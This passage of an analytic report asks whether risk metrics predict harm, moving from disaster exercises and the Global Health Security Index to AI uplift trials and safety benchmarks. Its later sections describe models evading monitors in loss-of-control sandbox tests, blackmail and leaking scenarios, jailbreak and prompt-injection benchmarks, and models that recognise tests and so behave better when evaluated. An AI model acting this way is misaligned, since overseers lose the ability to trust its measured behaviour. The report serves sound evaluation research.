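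So they had named the right kind of accident and the right human weakness. A plant manager who had chosen metrics from their list might have tracked how often valves stuck and how well crews handled small leaks in a simulator, and both would have been good choices.

One accident can provide limited support for a ranking. Suppose small leaks cause half of all meltdowns according to one model and a tenth according to another. A single meltdown caused by a small leak then multiplies the odds favoring the first model over the second by five. That is useful evidence, but someone with good reasons to prefer the second model could still reasonably keep it.

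The accident also didn't settle the argument about uncertainty. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report that defends the study against the charge of optimism, concludes that the study's average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also finds that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13, so the defenders largely agreed with Lewis on this point. An error shared by all the estimates would not change the ranking of accidents. But if each type of accident has its own error of that size, a type the analysts rated four times as likely as another could actually be less likely.

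### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, 270 experts met in Baton Rouge for an eight-day tabletop exercise about a hurricane hitting New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) directed the project, which cost $1 million according to CBS News. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee describes the fictional storm, Pam, as a strong, slow-moving Category 3 hurricane that brought 20 inches of rain and left 10 to 20 feet of water in the city. Planners expected that 200,000 to 300,000 people would need to be evacuated after the storm. They estimated that the response would require 800 search and rescue teams and 1,000 shelters open for 100 days, according to AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004*.

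Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months later and killed fewer than 2,000 people, far below the forecast. Most accounts of Pam give about 60,000 deaths, though Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) notes that others range from 25,000 to 100,000. Part of the difference arose because the modellers had deliberately made Pam slow to produce a higher surge, and Katrina moved faster. The exercise may also have saved some lives, since state and local officials said in Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) that they had put some of its ideas into practice. A forecast can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it, which makes such comparisons harder.

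The planners correctly wrote in their report that the federal government might have to send help before local officials requested it. Nobody put that part of the plan into effect, and after Katrina White House officials complained that Louisiana and New Orleans hadn't given FEMA full control of the relief effort. A good metric would therefore have been the number of hours before federal help arrives when nobody has requested it.

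The Hurricane Pam exercise was less accurate about the levees. In its scenario, the surge flowed over them, but in Katrina, levees and floodwalls broke. According to *Hurricane Pam Exercise*, neither Pam nor a 2000 exercise called Hurricane Zebra anticipated this. An official who took the scenario literally would have measured the levees' height but not their strength.

Senator Susan Collins said that the states had planned to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but that FEMA then reduced the funding. The organisers dropped the evacuation from the exercise and made the storm less severe. They also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina. A quantity that planners thought of may still be missing from an exercise's findings because they couldn't afford to include it.

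### Two influenza exercises before COVID-19

In Cygnus, a British exercise held from 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons practised managing the peak of an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) found that demand for hospital care, social care and the handling of the dead exceeded what local responders could provide, and that the organisations involved had no joint plans for this. Social care was under pressure even in normal times, and players worried about what would happen once staff fell ill and the virus spread among vulnerable people.

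These weaknesses were real, and COVID-19 exposed several of them, most painfully in care homes. The exercise was less useful for learning how to prevent infections, because it began at the peak and nobody had to decide how to avoid reaching one, for instance by testing travellers or tracing contacts. The choice of influenza also steered players towards antiviral drugs, and East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020) points out that the recommendations on distributing them were irrelevant to a coronavirus. Influenza's short incubation period leaves little time to trace contacts. COVID-19 had a longer one, which made tracing more promising, but people often passed the virus on before they had symptoms, so mass testing was needed. A planner who took metrics from Cygnus would have counted antiviral doses and mortuary places, but would have had no reason to count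 how many tests laboratories could process in a day.

*Pandemic influenza briefing paper*, an official document written after Cygnus, shows how a scenario's numbers become planning targets. It assumes that up to half of the population catches the disease, that 4% of those infected need hospital treatment, and that up to half of staff are absent over the course of the pandemic. In a city of 500,000 people, that would mean up to 10,000 hospital patients. These figures help a hospital estimate how many beds it needs, but they treat the number of infections as fixed, whereas in 2020 governments tried harder to change that number than any other.

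The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of four exercises, between January and August 2019. The City of Chicago (2019) describes the disease as H7N9, a type of influenza, spreading steadily from person to person. According to HuffPost, tourists in the scenario carried it out of China, and by the time it became a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. Knowledge (XXG)'s copy of the Wikipedia article on the exercise cites HHS's draft report for a forecast of 586,000 deaths. According to the same article, the main findings were that the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, agencies didn't know who was responsible for what, and HHS had trouble giving hospitals accurate information. Tabletap's *Crimson Contagion* reports that the twelve participating states struggled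 to request federal supplies because there was no standard procedure.

In both countries, the findings about organisations applied better to COVID-19 than those about the disease, because an agency that doesn't know its role will respond slowly to any virus. But some of these findings were easy to reach. Almost anyone could have predicted that a severe pandemic would overwhelm hospitals, without a three-day exercise involving 950 people. The more valuable findings are those officials would not have named beforehand. The lack of joint local plans is one, if they really didn't know about it.

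Finding a weakness did not always lead to fixing it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and took them forward. A table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists workstreams on surge capacity, but workstreams do not themselves add beds or nurses. The United States had almost no time to act on its exercise's findings. HHS dated its draft report October 2019 and its final *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading.

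### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index is the closest parallel to an expert-chosen AI capability metric. NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases. They worked with a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The score combined 34 indicators in six categories. The average was about 40, and the United States ranked first (83.5) and the United Kingdom second (77.9).

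*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The correlation between the Index ranking and the performance ranking was −0.41, so countries that the experts considered better prepared tended to do worse. Some of the data were poor, though. Recoveries made up a quarter of each country's result, but the paper lists a recovery rate of 0.45% for the United Kingdom and an impossible 124% for New Zealand.

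Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, also found a weak correlation (0.31) in the wrong direction, with more deaths per million in countries that scored higher on the Index. The Index agreed closely with the World Health Organization's own assessment of countries' preparedness (a correlation of 0.82). Neither score predicted deaths, even though agreement between two expert assessments is commonly used to argue that a measure is valid.

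The Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand reports that in data from before COVID-19, the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases fell by 4.8% for each ten-point rise in the Index. This correlation with familiar harms did not guarantee that the Index would work for a new one.

### What changed when researchers adjusted the death counts

The early comparisons had two obvious problems. Countries with good laboratories and registries score well on the Index and also record a larger share of their deaths. They also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed old people at much higher rates.

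Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They replaced reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They then calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate

The age-adjusted ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number that US rates would have produced in a population with the same age distribution, so 50,000 excess deaths against 40,000 gives a ratio of 1.25. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between the Index and excess mortality was 0.11, which is compatible with no relation. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower ratios, as the Index's makers would have hoped. Among countries with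 equal income per person, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

A correlation of −0.39 means that the Index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. Its parts differed a good deal.

| Part of the Index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| Risk environment (politics, society, infrastructure) | −0.59 |
| Government effectiveness, within risk environment | −0.60 |
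| Rapid response | −0.34 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
| Early detection | −0.26 |
| Exercising response plans, within rapid response | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation, within rapid response | −0.03 |

The best predictor was how well a country's government and society functioned in general, and measures specific to outbreaks did worse. The score for holding exercises had no clear relation to deaths, although whether a country holds exercises is a poor measure of how good they are. Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, so the strongest ones would probably predict somewhat less well in the next pandemic.

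Ledesma and colleagues found the overall relation using death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), but it disappeared when they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Only the risk environment was related to deaths under all three sets of estimates. The estimates differ most for countries with few records. In countries with Index scores below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. All three groups fill gaps in the records with statistical models that predict deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts resemble the Index's ingredients, part of the correlation comes from the model, just as a metric's correlation with harm in a wargame can come from the umpire's table.

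Several of the researchers worked at NTI, which co-produces the Index, but they still reported the unfavourable result. They also argue that the Index inventoried countries' resources and plans and did not forecast how they would behave. That is fair, but a government choosing where to spend money would still want to know whether a higher score means fewer deaths.

Other analyses disagree, for reasons that are partly understandable. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's data, for 177 countries up to September 2021, and adjusted for age, income and several other factors. It examined infection rates and the share of infected people who died separately, and found no meaningful relation between preparedness indices and either. Trust in government, trust between people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. If the relation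 is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections (uncertainty range 24% to 51%).

The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also depended on when deaths were counted. In the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between index scores and death rates of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. Data from spring 2020 alone would have suggested that preparedness was harmful. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how each correction changed the result 300 days after a country's first reported case. A 10% higher score was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths before correction, a 7% lower rate after correction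 for incomplete data, and a 10% lower rate after correction for age. The uncertainty range for the last estimate just reaches zero.

In the most recent analysis, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. When they pooled all the countries, higher Index scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the Index and emerging ones 47, so the pooled result may mostly reflect richer countries both scoring higher and losing fewer people.

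By the measure of a metric's value given at the start, a forecaster who already knows how rich a country is would then gain little from its Index score. Ledesma and colleagues did find a relation after adjusting for income, but only with IHME's estimates. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so Jang and colleagues haven't ruled one out. The Index probably contains some information about pandemic deaths, much of which a forecaster could have got from simpler facts about a country.

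The Public Health Communication Centre reports that the Index strongly predicted mortality outside island states but showed no meaningful relation to it in islands. New Zealand scored only 54 in 2019, but it could close its borders to the virus in a way that Belgium could not. An average over all countries would hide this difference. A capability score can likewise mean different things in different deployments.

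### Why remembered exercises are weak evidence

After a disaster, journalists and officials look for an exercise that resembled it, and they usually find one because organisations hold so many. Even if exercises had no predictive value and each had a 5% chance of looking strikingly like the next disaster, the chance that at least one of 100 would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. People then remember that exercise and forget the others. For example, far fewer people have heard of Hurricane Zebra than of Hurricane Pam, although both exercises concerned New Orleans.

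The same thing happens within a single exercise or study. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an essay about the study of that name, notes that the study made a huge number of small predictions and few salient ones. With so many, some were bound to match any accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Three Mile Island accident restored the study's credibility, and how that recovery made its success look inevitable in later histories.

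Researchers can't easily correct for this, because the records are incomplete. The National Academies report that several US agencies require a review after an exercise, but there is no standard way to conduct one or record the findings. Worries about legal liability also discourage frankness. The British government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, four years after the exercise. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* quotes a former senior source who said officials were reluctant to publish because "it would terrify people". HHS marked its draft report on Crimson Contagion for official use only. Reports made public by a leak or a disaster are not a fair sample of all reports.

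*Biodefense* (2021), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), is a step forward because it compares findings from several biological exercises with the response to COVID-19. But it covers only one disaster, which also prompted much of the interest in those exercises.

If investigators listed 50 quantities that could have mattered in a disaster, and an earlier exercise had named ten of them, a fair count would have to include the 40 it missed.

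| | Mattered | Did not matter | Share that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the exercise | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Not named | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The exercise did no better than picking ten quantities at random, because the quantities the players named were no more likely to matter than those they left out. A newspaper could still truthfully report that the exercise had predicted four of the disaster's main problems. Comparing the exercise with chance requires all four numbers, but stories about exercises that seemed to predict a disaster usually give only the number of correct predictions.

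The count would need a register in which organisers record every exercise before anything happens. They would have to word each claim so that someone could later mark it right or wrong, such as "requests for ventilators will take more than three days to reach the federal stockpile" rather than "coordination will be difficult". The researchers would have to fix in advance which disasters count, for example every hurricane in one country over ten years that kills more than 50 people, so that they couldn't pick the ones with a famous exercise. People who don't know which claims came from an exercise should decide which quantities mattered. The register should also record what officials did about each finding, because otherwise a problem they fixed would look like a false alarm.

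Finally, the researchers would need a baseline. They could ask similar officials who hadn't played to list ten quantities after an hour's thought. If four of those ten mattered too, the exercise added nothing beyond what an hour's thought would have provided. Organisers of AI exercises could start such a register now at almost no cost, by depositing a dated list of the quantities their players named and a second list from people who didn't play. Incidents with AI agents are frequent enough that the first comparisons could be made without waiting for a catastrophe.

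## Whether capability scores predict effects in trials and tests

Researchers can also check a metric by comparing a model's score with a separate measure that is closer to harm, such as what people achieve with the model's help or how the model behaves in a long simulation.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, language models were beating specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models help beginners do practical work.

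The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

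The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the counts had been five and four, the ratio would have been 1.23, so the trial can't show whether the models helped a little or hindered people. It does rule out a high success rate in the group with models. Four out of 77 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, while the researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40% of that group would succeed.

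The partial results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models succeeded about six days sooner and had more completions on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimate that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and on the core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, meaning no effect, and an analysis added afterwards deserves less weight than the planned one.

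The trial also showed that specialists can misjudge bottlenecks. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the technique by working beside someone experienced, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The other two core tasks were harder than expected. An analyst who had relied on expert opinion to pick the bottleneck might therefore have measured AI's help with the wrong step. The internet group's results alone showed this, so before paying to test AI's help with a supposed bottleneck, an analyst could check it with a pilot in which nobody uses AI. Hong and colleagues ran a pilot but still misjudged the difficulty, and they suggest larger pilots.

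### The same generation of models on written problems

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the same models but had them work at a computer. Their 57 participants worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect.

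| Measure | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Long virology problem with a key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the virology test, novices using AI models beat experts working without AI, who scored 22.2%. Someone who saw only the first row would expect a clear effect in the laboratory.

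Part of the explanation is that uplift also depends on the person using the model. A benchmark question contains the technical terms and the relevant facts, while a beginner in the laboratory has to work out what to ask and has trouble noticing a wrong answer. In the DNA task, people with models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Even on written problems, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, by 60.5% to 42.2% on the LAB-Bench benchmark.

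The second row of the table shows no benefit from the models. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had been given the scientific paper that the problem was based on. If they are right, a model's uplift will also look large or small depending on how good the control group's resources are. This result is less secure than the others, though, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

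These two studies don't measure how well benchmark scores predict uplift, which would require separate uplift estimates for models with different scores. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, which is realistic but gives one combined result for the whole generation of models. A trial that randomly assigned people to a weaker or a stronger model would better test the benchmark, although it would need many more participants.

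### What forecasters had expected

While the laboratory trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its main outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
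| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the actual success rates. They were much closer on the relative effect of AI: their medians imply that it raises the success rate by a third, almost the same as the ratio of 1.32 in the pooled analysis. Superforecasters expected AI to double the rate. With only 17 virologists and noisy answers, neither comparison is strong evidence about who should supply estimates for a risk model. But someone can estimate accurately how much AI helps while misjudging how hard a task is, and a risk model requires estimates of both.

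Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. These forecasters therefore treat a fivefold increase in laboratory success as roughly doubling the danger. A risk model needs this kind of link between a metric and harm, but the link here still rests on the forecasters' judgement.

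An article by one of the trial's organisers, published by METR, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. The benchmarks LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $2.9 million and $0.4 million, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The article proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies apply to every model. In the meantime a company might release a model that turns out to be more dangerous than its scores suggested, so the plan suits models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten, but not models that anyone can download.

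No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Its result comes from mid-2025 chatbots used by people with four hours of training in using them. Of these people, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

### A cyber trial that aged in months

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial in cybersecurity. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had 157 people attempt three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the estimated effects on completion rates were statistically insignificant. In the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people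 with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough skill or motivation to get started. *Decompiling the synergy* (2026), a separate study of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), also found that novices benefited most. Language models raised their rate of understanding by about 98%, to the level of experts, who gained little. If harm depends on how many people try something, a metric for the first step could matter even when few finish.

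RAND published the trial in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which a model runs commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the trial had eight hours, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process froze.

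The retest had no randomly drawn human participants and no control group, so it doesn't estimate uplift in the way the trial did. But it does show how quickly a trial result can stop applying. The 2025 chatbots advised people who then had to do the work, while the 2026 agents did it themselves. A forecaster who extrapolated from the trial by estimating how much the advice would improve would have missed this change. Trials that compare people with and without AI should therefore also include the AI working alone.

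### Short tasks or complete attacks

Evaluators can score a model on short, separate tasks or on a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to get through many steps in a row. A range resembles a real attack more closely than a single capture-the-flag challenge does, but whether it distinguishes between models better depends on how good the models are. As an invented example, suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has the same chance of completing each one.

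| Chance per step (score on short tasks) | Chance of completing all ten | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.5 |

In 20 runs of the complete attack, an evaluator would almost certainly see no successes from either of the two weaker models, although their scores on short tasks differ by ten points. The two stronger models have nearly identical scores on short tasks but differ clearly on the complete attack. The average number of steps completed distinguishes the models in both pairs. Measuring intermediate steps also helped in the laboratory trial, where it showed differences that were not visible in the main outcome.

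Counting completed steps can overstate a model's danger if one step is a bottleneck. A model that reliably completes nine steps but never the tenth would score very well and do little damage, so evaluators should report the step where the model failed as well as the average number of steps completed.

Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching saturation, and they cite the UK institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, as a sign that ranges may soon follow. The existing ranges contain vulnerable machines that nobody defends. Adding people who detect and counter the attack would make the test harder and more realistic, but much more expensive. The score would also depend on the defenders' skill, so testers would have to give two models equally skilled opponents to compare them fairly.

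In the retest, one model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. Testers who don't reset the machines between runs will overestimate the model that runs second.

### Safety benchmarks that rank models differently

Evaluators also need metrics of how models behave, and they need to know whether one test can represent safety in general. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of them, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, covered most of the models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user.

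The three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because the score is one minus the share of the harmful task that the model completes. A model that attempts the task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Improving only Llama-3.1-8B's general abilities could therefore lower its safety score.

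General ability can also raise a safety score. R-Judge's main score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means no relation. A developer could therefore report progress on R-Judge that came entirely from making the model more knowledgeable.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model recognised harmless records and how well it did on AgentHarm. The first seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between R-Judge scores and good behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets also weakened as models were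 added, from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25.

Another of their results therefore calls for caution. Across 21 models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). This would be important if it held for models in general, but it rests on about as many models as the relations that faded, and adding questions to the tests wouldn't make up for the small number of models.

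The closest agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with forbidden requests when someone uses tricks to get past their refusals (a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge). Their agreement is reassuring because both measure compliance with harmful requests, but it does not show what happens once a model is in use.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation within chemical and biological misuse. It scored twelve commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the usability of their answers when they did comply. Correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied. An evaluator who knew only a model's knowledge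 score could predict the other two only poorly, so a risk model that includes all three steps needs a metric for each.

### Predicting failures in a simulation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, came closer to testing a prediction. They assume that a loss of control requires a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to act on it, and the ability to evade monitoring. They divide these three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measure them with 29 tasks. The overall score is a product:

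loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

In an invented example, two models both score 0.5 on motive and 0.8 on capability, but one scores 0.1 on evasion and the other 0.6. Multiplying the three factors gives overall risk scores of 0.04 and 0.24, so the second model's score is six times as high. If the factors were added instead, its score would be only about a third higher.

To test the score, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for 400 simulated cases. In each case, a model worked through a long task in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no real damage. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, didn't notice. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For single combinations of model and scenario, it was 0.57.

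With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, so the relation is probably real but its strength is uncertain. At the lower correlation of 0.57, the score explains about a third of the variation between single combinations. Some of the rest is chance, since a failure rate based on 20 cases can easily be off by ten percentage points. For now, the score looks more useful for ranking models than for predicting which situation will cause a given model to fail.

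The score also seems to provide information that capability tests don't. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion.

The scenarios make the score more likely to predict well, however, because each combines one aspect from each factor, and the score is built from those same aspects. A test of deception should predict failures in a scenario that requires deception. This resembles a wargame in which the designer's rules link a metric to harm, although here the models' behaviour was real and could have contradicted the prediction. Short tests that predict the results of long ones are worth having simply because they are cheaper to run. A team that had never seen the 13 aspects could write scenarios that test the score harder.

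A sandbox test also can't measure how often a deployed model would encounter such temptations. If a model fails in 30% of the scenarios but encounters a comparable situation once in a million tasks, its expected failures are 0.3 per million tasks. A second model that fails in half as many scenarios but works where such situations are ten times as common would be expected to fail five times as often. A better monitor than GPT-4.1 would lower both models' failure rates, perhaps by different amounts.

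### Checking safe tasks against dangerous ones

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every uplift trial uses a safer task in its place. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check such proxy tasks. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions and calculate how similar any two are. A proxy would count as evidence about a more distant target only after it had predicted people's performance on other tasks within a similarity range fixed beforehand.

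Their suggested minimum is an R² above 0.25 on tasks the researchers hadn't used to fit the prediction. R² is the share of the squared error that a prediction removes, compared with guessing the average every time. If uplift typically varies by 20 percentage points from task to task, an R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error to about 17 points. That is a modest improvement to base a release decision on, but few metrics in use have met even this minimum.

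The last step is the weak point, because all the tasks used for checking have to be safe and the target isn't. If making the weapon differs from the safe tasks in an important way, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials or the need for secrecy, the check can't detect that difference. The method is still better than choosing a proxy for its apparent similarity to the target, because researchers have to state which similarities they are relying on.

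Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They measure uplift as the success rate of people with AI divided by the rate of people alone. If some people succeed with AI but nobody succeeds alone, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that AI has enabled something new. In a small trial, the lack of unaided successes could easily be luck. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 36% chance that a group of 20 will include none of them.

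They also recommend planning trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold increase, with a 95% chance of detecting it. By the formula used earlier for the hospital exercise, detecting a fivefold rise from the 6.6% in the laboratory trial would take about 53 people per group, fewer than took part. Detecting a doubling would take more than 500. Hong and colleagues therefore had a good chance of detecting a fivefold rise but little chance of detecting a doubling. Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk a doubling would add, which has to be estimated with the risk model.

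Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. A company could then estimate a new model's uplift without running another trial, which would answer the question that the two biology studies leave open. But each completed trial yields only one or a few data points, and an equation with five benchmarks needs far more than five data points. The cyber retest suggests that an equation fitted to chatbots might also fail for agents.

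### How a metric loses value after people choose it

A metric that passes all these checks can still stop working, often because people use it. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it. They graded the benchmarks on five qualities, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark keeps its value over time. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one quality. The grades rest on the researchers' own estimates of likelihood and severity, and five people who graded the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately.

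One threat to a benchmark's longevity is that developers can run it as often as they like and keep whichever version of a model scores best, even if they never train on the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions with the same true ability, and chance moves each test score by about three points. The best of the 20 will score about six points too high. A benchmark's owner can reduce this effect by limiting how often developers may run the test. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers make faster progress with benchmarks they can download freely. Owners could keep a public version for research and a private one for decisions about release.

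Models that recognise tests cause a different error. Apollo Research ran into this problem with Claude 4.6, which often remarked that it was being evaluated. Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 10% of tasks when it believes the task is real and in none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. If its successor recognises 95%, the rate falls to 0.5%, which looks like a fourfold improvement although behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a model recognises a test and report that beside the result. Huang and colleagues count a model's awareness of its situation as a risk in itself, which they class under evasion.

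Scoring rules can matter as much as the model's behaviour. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

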